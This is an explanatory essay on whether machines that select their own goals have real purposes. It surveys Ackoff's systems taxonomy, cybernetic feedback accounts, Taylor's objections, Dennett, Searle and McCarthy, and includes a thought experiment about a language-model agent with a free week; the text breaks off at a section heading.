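# Do artificial systems that choose their own goals have real purposes?

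## What the question asks

Whether a machine can have purposes of its own is a question in both philosophy and systems theory, the study of how parts work together as a whole. In 1971 the systems theorist Russell Ackoff defined a purposeful system as one that selects its ends as well as its means and can change its goals while conditions stay constant. He concluded that such a system displays will. Engineers have since built machines that at least appear to fit this definition. Either these machines have wills, or they only appear to fit, or the definition leaves something out.

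### Ends and means

An end is what an action is for, and a means is whatever someone does to bring an end about. A woman walks to the station to catch a train, and she catches the train to visit her brother. Catching the train is her end in walking and also a means to the visit. It is an instrumental end because she wants it for the sake of something else. A final end is one that a person wants for itself.

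We can find the final end by asking "Why?" until the answers run out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observes in *True Believers* (1981) that a few answers normally end the questioning, among them survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, because people don't need a further reason to want these things.

The distinction matters because many machines already choose instrumental ends. A passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination, and the taxi works out the route, the lane changes and which gap in the traffic to aim for. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton report that humans still mostly set the end goals of AI systems, while the systems choose sub-goals and plans. They add that the idea of agency doesn't require this arrangement, since people and other natural agents form and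 revise their end goals too.

### Serving a purpose and having one

A hammer's purpose is derived, meaning that the hammer has it only because a maker or user gave it one. A carpenter who wants to put up a shelf has an original purpose, because nobody else has to give it to her. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) calls tools "extensions of our purposes". He thinks this explains why people so readily say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, since they are attributing some of their own mental life to the door.

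People disagree about whether even a thermostat has a goal. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) described a simple thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy admitted that anyone can understand a thermostat perfectly well without these ascriptions, and that he was partly trying to provoke, but he maintained that they were legitimate. He also saw a modest benefit in them, because the same beliefs and goal apply to thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

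Searle would have none of it. In his view the study of mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise has refuted itself. He says openly that he is asserting this and not arguing for it. He does have an argument about the cost, though: if the thermostat qualifies, so do the telephone and the adding machine, and a science of mind can no longer tell minds apart from anything else. (The quarrel is mostly about belief, but goals go along with it, because McCarthy expects that the two need joint treatment.)

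Dennett's position is harder to place. He calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention, because so little ties it to heat. The same mechanism, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Engineers could give it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything else. Dennett thinks it would eventually have real beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, but he draws no sharp line where those beliefs begin.

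*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers another way to measure the gap. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food therefore connects facts that physiology would leave separate. A basic thermostat does badly on this measure because one mechanism explains every click of its switch. Saying that it wants the room at 65 degrees connects no facts that the wiring diagram doesn't already connect.

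### Two questions in one

Whether machines that choose their own goals have real purposes is really two questions. The first is whether a given system behaves like one that chooses its own goals. The second is whether, if it does, that behavior amounts to the system having a will, intention or purpose of its own.

Experiments can help show how a system behaves. An investigator can give it several possible goals, hold the conditions steady, and record which goals it pursues and when it switches. It is much less clear that more such experiments could settle whether the system's purposes are its own, because two people might agree about everything it has done and will do and still disagree about that.

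A system might also have ends of its own without having selected them. Chai and Railton describe the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. The larva doesn't seem to select its ends, but no maker or user gave them to it (unless natural selection counts as a maker), so there is at least a case for calling them its own.

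When an engineer calls a piece of software an "agent", the label leaves both questions open, because the word has broad and narrow uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency describes a very broad sense, in which anything that acts on anything else is an agent, and a much narrower, more usual sense that covers only the performance of intentional actions. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, and count a robotic vacuum cleaner as a modest example.

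### Three readings of "genuine"

A lot depends on what would make a purpose genuine. There are three broad views, and it helps to give them names.

On the *behavioural* reading, a system has real purposes if it behaves in the right way. Dennett is the best-known defender of this reading. Taking his "intentional stance" means treating a system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On his view, if this method reliably predicts a large amount of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them.

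Dennett requires the intentional stance to predict something we didn't already know, which keeps it from attributing purposes to everything. A lectern could be said to want to stay where it is, but everyone already knew it would stay there. He also denies that purposes exist only in the observer's mind. People are free to take up the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective matter. In his example, Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone would still miss a real pattern if they never noticed that a stockbroker can place the same order through countless different finger movements and vocal sounds, with the same effect on the market.

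The *structural* reading also requires the right internal organisation. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), contrasts accounts of AI agency based on patterns in behaviour with accounts based on real internal representations, meaning states inside the system that stand for its goals and that it calculates with. Shea points out that a behavioural account already requires coherence, because a system that kept undoing its own work would show no clear pattern. A structural account doesn't guarantee coherence, since a machine could have excellent representations of two goals and achieve neither because at each moment it sacrificed one for the other. Shea concludes that structural accounts need to add mechanisms that trade goals off against each other in a fairly stable way.

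The behavioural and structural readings may differ little in practice. Dennett himself argues that behaviour as versatile as a person's severely limits what could be going on inside. And a structural test can be very permissive, since McCarthy's thermostat passed even though he preferred structural definitions to behavioural ones.

On the *demanding* reading, a real purpose requires something more, which neither behaviour nor the organisation of a program supplies. Searle argues for this with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, matches Chinese characters by their shapes using rules written in English, and hands out answers that a native speaker could have given. He is running the program without understanding the Chinese. Searle infers that running a program is never sufficient for intentionality, the property of a thought or desire that makes it about something.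 He says intentionality requires causal powers equal to those of a brain, but leaves open whether other materials could have them.

Consciousness and life are other candidates for the missing ingredient. Chai and Railton separate access consciousness, in which a system represents its own mental states and uses them to guide what it does, from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of pains and colours. They see little reason at present to attribute phenomenal consciousness to AI agents, and they stress that it is poorly understood. Life is a separate condition, since the sponge larva is alive but it would be bold to claim that it feels anything. The demanding reading therefore covers several views, and people who hold different ones can disagree about whether the same machine has real purposes.

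### Programs, reinforcement learning and language-model agents

A program is a set of rules that a computer follows. The rules operate on symbols purely by their form, which is the feature that Searle's thought experiment exploits. McCarthy drew attention to a related point: anyone with the complete text of a program could, in principle, find out what it will do in any environment by simulating the two together, without ever mentioning a belief or a goal. (In practice, he added, the simulation might be a billion times too slow.)

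In reinforcement learning, engineers define a reward, a number that measures how well the system has done, instead of writing down the right action for each situation. The system tries things out and learns a policy, a rule that takes the current situation and returns either an action or the probability of each possible action. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

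Chai and Railton use AlphaGo as an example. This program for the board game Go played large numbers of games against itself, kept track of its wins and losses, and from these developed policies for a vast range of board positions. It learned to maximise expected long-term reward, so it could give up some stones in order to win much later. A related program, AlphaZero, learned without human games to imitate and found entirely new moves. Nobody picked those moves for it, but people did set winning as its goal, and AlphaZero had no way to choose a different goal, such as making pretty shapes on the board.

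A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a language model, a large neural network that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own, the model only responds to prompts. To turn it into an agent, engineers add a memory, some tools (such as web search or the ability to run code) and a loop. In this loop, an ordinary program sends the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces text, which may include a command. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the record, and sends the instructions and updated record back to the model. This repeats until the job is finished or time runs out.

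In Chai and Railton's example, a user asks such an agent for a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, it might look up showings and reviews, consider what the user has liked before, and buy the ticket. If there is a purpose here, it isn't obvious whether it belongs to the model, to the whole loop, or only to the person who wanted to see a film.

### The free week

Suppose a library gives a language-model agent a collection of letters between mathematicians to transcribe. The agent finishes with a week of paid computing time left. Its instructions don't cover what to do with the time, and no one is around to ask. It could run a computer test of an unproved guess about prime numbers from one of the letters, tidy the library's messy records, or write a story about two of the correspondents. It chooses to test the guess, and writes in its log that it would like to know whether the guess is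 true.

We can keep asking why the agent would pursue each project. If it had tidied the records, the natural explanation would be that its instructions tell it to be useful to the library, so the tidying would be a means to an end that the library had set. That explanation could be stretched a little to cover the conjecture, but it fits the story worst.

Someone who holds the behavioural reading would look at what the agent does for the rest of the week, such as whether it finds another way to do a calculation that crashes, and whether it stops checking numbers if a counterexample turns up on Wednesday. The belief that it wants to settle the conjecture should predict this behaviour better than rival guesses do. The log entry is also evidence, but it is harder to interpret. Dennett regards a person's unforced word as the best evidence of what that person wants, but he also notes that having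 to put a desire into words often makes it more specific than it was. Language models add another difficulty, because a model that had learned from the writings of curious people would produce a sentence like the one in the log.

A defender of the structural reading would look for an internal state that represents the conjecture's being settled, was selected over the alternatives, and now guides each step. McCarthy suggested calling an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. An investigator who found the relevant state might change only that state and see whether the agent starts on a short story instead. Shea's point about coherence also applies. If the agent deletes Monday's results on Tuesday to make room for the story, then deletes the story on Wednesday, it may represent both goals without being organised to pursue either.

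Good answers to these questions would not persuade a defender of the demanding reading. On Searle's view, a clerk could work through the agent's program by hand and produce the same log without caring about the conjecture or even knowing it existed. Someone who thinks real purposes require consciousness would ask whether the agent feels any curiosity, while someone who thinks they require life would ask whether it has needs of its own, so that things could go well or badly for it.

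## Purpose as behaviour controlled by feedback

An early version of the behavioural reading came from engineering work in the Second World War. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour in a way that applies equally to people, cats and torpedoes. Wiener and Bigelow had developed systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of self-regulating devices, the three men realised that a machine had to be directed at a goal to behave as a human operator would. Their paper became one of the starting points of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

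### Active, purposeful and random behaviour

An observer using this method ignores what is inside the object and studies how its output (any change it makes in its surroundings) relates to its input (any outside event that changes it). Behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that this definition covers almost everything, so they divided behaviour into kinds.

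They first called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, because all its energy comes from the throw. More surprisingly, a soaring bird is also passive, because it steers by using energy that stays in the air around it.

They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that hits a ship has reached such a condition.

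Only some machines are purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock serves its maker's purpose and moves in an orderly way, but its hands aren't working toward any final condition. A marksman can use a gun for a definite purpose, but the gun works just as well when he fires it at random. In a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, reaching a goal is part of how the machine operates. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful" and note that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for them.

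"Intrinsically" could mislead here. Unlike the gun, the torpedo steers itself toward the ship, and that is a real difference. But the navy built or bought the torpedo because it wanted the ship sunk. The torpedo's purpose can therefore be intrinsic in the 1943 sense and still be derived from the navy's.

The phrase "may be interpreted" worried even Rosenblueth and colleagues, who defended it by pointing to voluntary action. When a woman decides to drink from a glass of water, she chooses to drink, and the right muscles contract without her choosing them. They call this a physiological fact. They suggest it explains why physiologists who stimulate the motor regions of the brain don't reproduce voluntary movement, because the electrode triggers the outgoing signals without triggering a purpose. This defence is odd because it relies on what happens inside the person, while their method began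 by leaving out the inside of the object. They still conclude that their definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keep the concept because they find it useful.

### Correcting the remaining error

Feedback makes the definition more precise. In the broad engineering sense, a machine has feedback if some of its output returns to it as input. The feedback is positive if the returning signal adds to the original one, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the word in a narrower sense, for cases where an object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. This is negative feedback, because the object uses the returning signal to reduce that distance.

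*The Things We Do* illustrates feedback with a car's cruise control. The driver reaches the speed she wants, say 65 miles per hour, and presses a button. Suppose a hill then slows the car to 55. The error, which is the set speed minus the present speed, is now 10. If, as a simplification, the controller removes half of the error each second, it adds 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the speed rises from 55 to 60, 62.5, 63.75 and so on. If the car later runs downhill and reaches 71, the error is −6 and the controller takes off 3. The controller uses only the error, so it needs no information about hills.

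In symbols:

new speed = old speed + *k* × (65 − old speed)

Here *k* is 0.5. Any value between 0 and 2 gets the car to 65 or as close as anyone likes, although with values above 1 it swings above and below 65 on the way. If *k* is 2.5, the correction is too strong. Starting from 55, the car goes to 80, then 42.5, then 98.75, and each error is bigger than the last.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe how a machine that chases a moving light can fail. It overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and eventually misses the light altogether. They found this strikingly similar to the behaviour of a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets nearer, and the water spills. They guessed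 that the main job of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The guess is a good example of what they wanted from comparing animals with machines, since it treats a medical symptom as an engineering fault.

Some purposeful behaviour gets no feedback once it has started. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve signals from its eye probably couldn't reach its muscles in time to change the movement. An engineer could likewise aim a machine at a lamp even though the machine can't detect light. Rosenblueth and colleagues aren't quite consistent, because they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They seem to mean that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point, if only before it starts.

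Their last division separates predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to. A cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. They thought the nervous systems of rats and dogs probably rule out third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this limit might be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

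Rosenblueth and colleagues also try to restore the word "teleology", the explanation of things by their purposes, to scientific use. Scientists distrusted the word because it seemed to require a later event, such as the torpedo hitting the ship, to cause an earlier one, such as its turn toward the ship. Negative feedback doesn't require this. At each moment the torpedo turns in response to its present error, and the turn changes the error it responds to next. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, and see no conflict between teleology in that sense and determinism.

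### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought Rosenblueth and colleagues' definitions were far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also complained that they never define "correlation". He took them to mean it in the ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship.

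Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of a goal depends on the word "relationship", which they use loosely. A clock that runs down at midnight has reached a definite relationship in time with midnight, but nobody would say that it had been trying to stop. If any relationship counts, nearly every process that ends has reached a goal, so they need to explain which ones count. That is hard to do without asking what somebody wanted.

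Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They listed Taylor's objections to their criteria for purposeful behaviour, definition of behaviour, notion of vagueness, use of "correlation", and claim that a system may reach a final condition. They remarked, with some irritation, that he seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also offered a new case, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls drove it instead of a person.

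Whether a human or a machine is driving might make very little difference to someone predicting where the car will go. The man should jump behind a wall in either case. But the example rests on the assumption that analysing behaviour is the same as analysing purpose, which Taylor disputed. The police would want to ask a human driver why he did it. If they found only machinery, they would look for whoever had set it to chase the man. Someone who holds the demanding reading can accept everything Rosenblueth and Wiener say about the car's movements and still think only the human driver had a purpose.

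In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties and that he should have given his own account of purpose. His account depends on belief and desire, in a broad sense that doesn't require conscious thought. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even though he had never considered the question. Taylor also noted that an agent doesn't have to watch his own behaviour to know his purpose. He repeated his doubt that anyone can identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes. He added that the feedback thesis wasn't new, since the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical one in 1917, with the thermostat as one of his examples.

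Taylor's point about self-knowledge seems strong. The woman with the glass knows that she wants a drink before her arm moves, so a person can know at least some purposes before observing any behaviour. His appeal to belief and desire is less effective at excluding machines. Once beliefs can be tacit, McCarthy could say that a thermostat has them, and Dennett could ascribe them to any system whose behaviour he can reliably predict by doing so. To exclude the torpedo, Taylor would need to explain why its beliefs and desires aren't real, which leads back to the original question of whether its purposes are real.

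### The missing goal-object

A system can look for something that doesn't exist. Expeditions went into the South American interior to find El Dorado, a supposed city of gold, and the explorers clearly had a purpose. But the 1943 definition describes a goal as a relationship between the behaving object and something else, and the explorers could not reach such a relationship with a city that didn't exist. Feedback doesn't explain their purpose either, because a nonexistent city sends no signals and there is no distance to it that they could reduce. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this objection, called the difficulty of the missing goal-object.

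Machines can also pursue a target that isn't there. If a torpedo's sensors pick up a false echo, the torpedo will turn toward empty water. It behaves just as it would if a ship were there, so it would be strange to call its behaviour purposeful when there is a ship and random when there isn't.

One solution is to say that the explorers and the torpedo contain something that represents the goal. An explorer's mental map guides him whether or not it matches anything on the ground. This is plausible, but it requires looking inside the system, which the 1943 method was meant to avoid, and it brings the account closer to the structural reading.

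The other solution still relies only on behaviour, but it includes what the system would have done in other circumstances. If a ship had been where the echo seemed to come from, the torpedo would have hit it. We can then define a system's goal as what it tends to bring about over a range of circumstances, even if it fails to do so this time.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers, including Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, worked with tendencies of this kind. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, groups them with Wiener under a single "systems approach", which he explains in Nagel's terms. On this approach, a goal-directed system's behaviour is both plastic and persistent. It is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts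 when something threatens to keep it from that state.

Bedau's example is the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 per cent water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the level is restored. The kidneys and muscles can do this after many different disturbances, and neither has to respond the same way every time.

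Under this definition, a torpedo following a false echo still has a purpose, because it can hit ships from many directions and corrects its course when something pushes it aside. The search for El Dorado is harder to account for, because no path leads to the city from any starting point. We have to ask what the explorers would have done if the city had existed, and decide which features of that imaginary world count.

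A marble in a bowl is a more serious counterexample. The marble can roll to the bottom from anywhere on the side, by many different paths, so its behaviour is plastic. It rolls back after every nudge, so its behaviour is persistent. But hardly anyone thinks the marble has the goal of being at the bottom. Nagel admitted that without a further condition the definition would cover "well nigh all processes", and would then be superfluous.

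He tried to add one by requiring independent variables, meaning that the value of one at a given moment doesn't restrict the values of the others. Bedau takes this to require at least two such variables, and notes that it excludes the marble and a simple pendulum. But it doesn't exclude a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, because temperature and gravity vary independently. Requiring two independent forces that pull the system back wouldn't solve the problem, because a steel pendulum above a magnet has two, and the magnet doesn't give it a goal.

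Nagel later asked where the balance between disturbance and correction comes from. James Watt's governor, invented in 1788, has two metal balls on a spinning shaft. When a steam engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the balls. The balance exists only because of how the parts fit together, and Nagel thought this made the engine and governor goal-directed. Bedau replies that the marble's balance also depends on how the parts fit together, since the marble no longer rolls back if someone smashes the bowl.

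The 1943 classification would have excluded the marble at the first step, because its energy comes from the nudge and from gravity, which makes its behaviour passive. But this exclusion is easy to avoid. To show that complexity doesn't give a system purposes either, Bedau describes contraptions that include a pendulum with a steel bob over a battery-powered electromagnet. If the battery is part of the system, the system supplies some of its own energy, and it still doesn't seem to want anything.

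Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed because its rolling back has no value to anyone or anything. The same marble and bowl would be part of a goal-directed system if they were an organ that helped a creature keep its balance, or if people used them to measure how steady a table is, even though the marble would move in the same way. Bedau thinks that a creature, or even a plant, has interests of its own, but that the whirlpool in a draining bath has none, even though it needs a constant supply of water to keep going.

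If Bedau is right, we can't tell whether a system has a goal by studying its movement alone. Of his two examples, the organ serves the creature that contains it, while the measuring instrument serves someone else and so has only a derived purpose. A torpedo seems much more like the instrument.

Someone who holds the behavioural reading doesn't have to accept this. Dennett requires that talk of goals predict something we didn't already know. This would exclude the marble without mentioning value, since anyone who has seen a marble in a bowl knows where it will end up. Bedau objects to making goals depend on human interest, because undiscovered forms of life have goals that interest nobody, but this objection doesn't apply to Dennett, whose patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. Dennett's requirement does make the difference between a marble and a governor one of degree, which he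 accepts, while Bedau thinks the difference is one of kind.

### Fixed goals and goals open to discussion

Gordon Pask, himself a British cybernetician, also complained that the idea of a goal-directed system was unsatisfactory. He distinguished systems with built-in goals from systems whose goals can be stated and revised in conversation. An observer has to work out a torpedo's goal by watching it or asking its makers, whereas a ship's pilot can say which port he is heading for, and the captain can give him a reason to head for another.

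Unlike the earlier accounts, Pask's contrast allows for a system that keeps working while its goal changes. But conversation can change a goal in different ways. The captain might order the pilot to a new port. A pilot who always obeyed the last order would have goals that were easy to revise, but he would never select one himself. Or the pilot might hear that there is fever in the first port and decide for himself that the second is better. Even then, he may only have found a better means of landing the cargo safely.

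Feedback corrects the torpedo's course and prediction shortens its path, but the torpedo can't choose a different target, such as the open sea instead of the ship. A cruise control's goal can change from 65 to 55, but only when the driver resets it. Persistence and plasticity don't explain how a system came to have its goal, since they describe only how it reaches a given state. In Ackoff's terms, the torpedo is at most a goal-seeking system, which chooses among means to one fixed outcome.

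Rosenblueth and colleagues came close to including the choice of purposes in their account. In their example of the glass of water, they said that a person acting voluntarily selects a specific purpose. They used this to show that purposes are real, but none of the categories in the classification they then drew up involves selecting a purpose.

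## Ackoff's definition of a purposeful system

Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, included systems that select their own purposes, which the 1943 classification had left out. He was mainly interested in organisations such as companies. He complained that researchers used different words for the same thing and the same word for different things. He claimed credit only for how he had fitted the concepts in his paper together, not for the concepts themselves. His definition of a purposeful system is the twenty-first of thirty-two and depends on several earlier ones.

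Ackoff defines a system as a set of at least two elements, each connected to all the others directly or indirectly. Its state at a given moment is the set of relevant properties it has then, and which properties are relevant depends on the research. A heating engineer, for example, will record the temperature of a house and ignore the colour of its doors. Two observers can therefore disagree about whether a system's state has changed even if they agree on every fact about it. A system's environment is everything outside it that can affect its state.

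### Reactions, responses and acts

Ackoff first sorted the changes in a system by what brings them about. A reaction is a change for which some other event is sufficient. A light that comes on when someone flips a switch is reacting. A response is a change for which another event is necessary but not sufficient. A man who turns on a lamp when it gets dark is responding to the darkness, which gave him a reason but didn't force him. An act is a change for which no event in the environment is necessary or sufficient, because changes inside the system bring it about.

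The idea of a response relies on a relation that the philosopher Edgar Singer called "producer-product". In *From Mechanistic to Systemic Thinking*, a talk on the history of science, Ackoff (1993) explained this relation with Singer's example of an acorn. An acorn is necessary for an oak but not sufficient, because it also needs soil and moisture and won't grow if it's thrown into the ocean. Ackoff thought that the older picture, in which every event has a sufficient cause, left no room for free will or choice, although people still believed they had both.

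The relation between acorn and oak doesn't by itself imply choice. The acorn isn't sufficient for the oak, but neither the acorn nor the soil chooses anything. Likewise, if a stimulus isn't sufficient for a response, the other factor may be something other than a choice.

Ackoff says that much human behaviour consists of acts, which he calls self-determined and autonomous. But he also counts it as an act when a computer changes its own state or its environment because of its own program. A grandfather clock striking noon seems to qualify too, if we ignore whoever wound it. An act in this sense only has to start inside the system, even if a programmer wrote every line of code that led to it.

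### From thermostats to game-playing computers

Ackoff then classifies whole systems by how they behave and what outcome their behaviour produces. The lowest class is the state-maintaining system. It can react in only one way to any given event, it reacts differently to different events, and these reactions all produce the same state. His example is a heating system that turns on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm. McCarthy said such a device had a goal, but Ackoff says only that it has the function of maintaining the temperature. He reserves goals for systems that have some choice about what to do.

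Ackoff puts the compass in the same class, since it points north in many different environments. The marble in a bowl seems to belong there too, but this isn't a problem for him, because he doesn't claim that anything in this class has a goal.

A goal-seeking system can respond in different ways to the same event, in an unchanging environment, until it produces a particular outcome, which is its goal. Ackoff's example is an electronic rat in a maze. When the rat runs into a wall, it turns right. If another wall stops it, it goes in the opposite direction, and if that fails, it goes back the way it came. A rat with a memory can also follow the successful path the next time. Ackoff also classifies systems with automatic pilots as goal-seeking.

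He thinks that only goal-seeking systems and the classes above them can learn, because learning means becoming more efficient at reaching a goal while conditions stay the same. To find a system's efficiency, we take each course of action open to it and multiply the probability that the system selects it (P) by the probability that it then produces the outcome (E). We then add up the results:

efficiency = P₁E₁ + P₂E₂ + …

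Suppose the rat reaches a fork and is equally likely to go either way. The right-hand path gives it a 90% chance of leaving the maze before its battery dies, and the left-hand path gives it a 30% chance. Its efficiency is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, which is 0.6. If experience leads it to take the right-hand path 90% of the time, its efficiency rises to 0.84. The rat has got better at leaving the maze, but that is still the only outcome it pursues.

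Ackoff uses "choice" in a modest sense when he says that a goal-seeking system has a choice of behaviour. His example combines two state-maintaining parts. One part closes any open windows when the room gets colder. If the room is still too cold a little later, the other part turns on the furnace. Each part only reacts, yet Ackoff counts the pair as goal-seeking. The pair's only "choice" is to turn on the furnace if closing the windows didn't work. If choosing an end requires no more than this, a system could choose its ends without having much of a will.

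A multi-goal-seeking system has different goals, and its initial state determines which one it pursues. If the goals have a common property, the system is also purposive, and its purpose is to produce that property. Ackoff's example is a computer with programs for tic-tac-toe and checkers. Winning at tic-tac-toe and winning at checkers are different outcomes, but both involve winning a game, so the computer's purpose is to win games. The computer chooses its moves but not which game to play, because that usually depends on an outside instruction.

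Ackoff summarised the scheme in a table, which looks like this in plainer words:

| Type of system | Behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Varies, but each event settles it | Always the same |
| Goal-seeking | Varies, and the system chooses it | Always the same |
| Multi-goal-seeking or purposive | Varies, and the system chooses it | Varies, but the initial state settles it |
| Purposeful | Varies, and the system chooses it | Varies, and the system chooses it |

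### What only a purposeful system can do

Ackoff's definition of a purposeful system has two parts. While its internal or external state stays the same, the system must have more than one way of reaching a given outcome. It must also be able to reach different outcomes, both when its state changes and when it doesn't. Ackoff concludes that such a system can change its goals under constant conditions.

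Systems in Ackoff's lower classes already meet most of this definition. The electronic rat can produce the same outcome in different ways while its environment stays the same, so requiring this ability doesn't separate purposeful systems from goal-seeking ones. It does exclude a jukebox that plays songs at random but has only one way of playing each song. Producing different outcomes in different states doesn't separate purposeful systems from purposive ones either, since the game-playing computer does that whenever someone asks for a different game. Of these three classes, only purposeful systems can produce different outcomes in the same state, so what distinguishes them is the ability to change goals under constant conditions.

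Suppose an investigator gives three systems 100 trials each and restores the same state before every trial. There are two possible outcomes, A and B. For the library's agent, A might be testing the conjecture about prime numbers and B might be tidying the records. The results could look like this:

| System | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | 100 times, always by the same means | Never |
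| Goal-seeking | 100 times: 60 by one means, 40 by another | Never |
| Purposeful | 70 times: 45 by one means, 25 by another | 30 times: 20 by one means, 10 by another |

The goal-seeking system's split between 60 and 40 is only between means of producing A. It would still be a goal-seeking system if it had a thousand ways of producing A. The purposeful system differs because it also produced B 30 times, although its recorded state had not changed.

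A purposive system would produce the same results as the goal-seeking one, because the investigator kept it in a single state. To see the difference, the investigator would have to change the state, perhaps by sending it a new instruction. The purposive system might then produce B in all of the next 100 trials.

Ackoff calls human beings the most familiar examples of purposeful systems, but nobody could run this experiment on a person. A woman who has chosen tea 99 times may remember doing so and be sick of tea. She would count as being in the same state on the hundredth trial only if the investigator decided her memory wasn't relevant. An investigator can restore many computer programs exactly from a saved copy, so the definition is easier to test on machines than on people.

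### Relative value

A system that can choose between outcomes can also value them differently. Ackoff defines an outcome's relative value to a purposeful system as the probability that the system will produce it when the system could obtain any of the possible outcomes with certainty. The outcomes must be exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them will happen, so their relative values add up to 1. If A and B were both certain to succeed in the trials, and the results are a fair guide to the probabilities, A has a relative value of about 0.7 and B of about 0.3, and Ackoff would say that the system prefers A.

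Without the condition about certainty, we might confuse what a system prefers with what it finds easy. Someone who would rather be a concert pianist may train as an accountant because the chances of success are much better. The numbers of pianists and accountants therefore depend on the odds as well as on what people want. To find the relative values, we would need to know what people would choose if they were certain to succeed in either career.

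The same problem can arise in the trials. Suppose B always succeeds but A fails half the time, and the investigator runs trials until the system has produced A 70 times and B 30 times. The system will have needed about 140 attempts at A and 30 at B, so it will have tried for A about 82 per cent of the time, not 70. Even 82 per cent might understate its preference for A, since it might try for A more often if A were certain to succeed.

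Relative value describes a system's choices but doesn't explain them. If someone asks why the system usually produces A, answering that A has a relative value of 0.7 only restates how often the system would produce A.

Ackoff allows relative values from 0 to 1 inclusive, which makes it hard to identify purposeful systems by their past choices. A mother who can have either her child's safety or a free lunch will choose her child's safety 100 times out of 100, so her record looks just like that of a goal-seeking system. Ackoff can still call her purposeful, because his definition concerns what a system *can* do, and she could choose the lunch. But no number of such choices would show that she could have chosen otherwise.

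### Goals, objectives and ideals

Ackoff distinguishes three kinds of preferred outcome according to when a purposeful system can obtain them. It can obtain a goal within a specified period. It can't obtain an objective within that period, but it can over a longer one. It can never fully obtain an ideal, though it can keep getting closer. For a high-school student, passing the first year is a goal and graduating is an objective. Error-free observation is an ideal of science, because scientists can keep reducing their errors but can't reduce them to zero.

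An ideal-seeking system is a purposeful system that, after each success, looks for another goal and objective closer to its ideal. Ackoff says it must have a concept of perfection, or of what is ultimately desirable, and pursue it systematically.

He also claims that only a purposeful system can pursue an objective, because the system has to change goals after reaching each one. This doesn't seem to follow. Passing her first year itself changes the student's conditions. A delivery robot that drives to the next address on its list after each delivery also changes goals, but the list determines each new goal, which would make the robot purposive at most. And since the student wants to pass each year in order to graduate, she can change goals every summer without changing her objective.

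### The step to will

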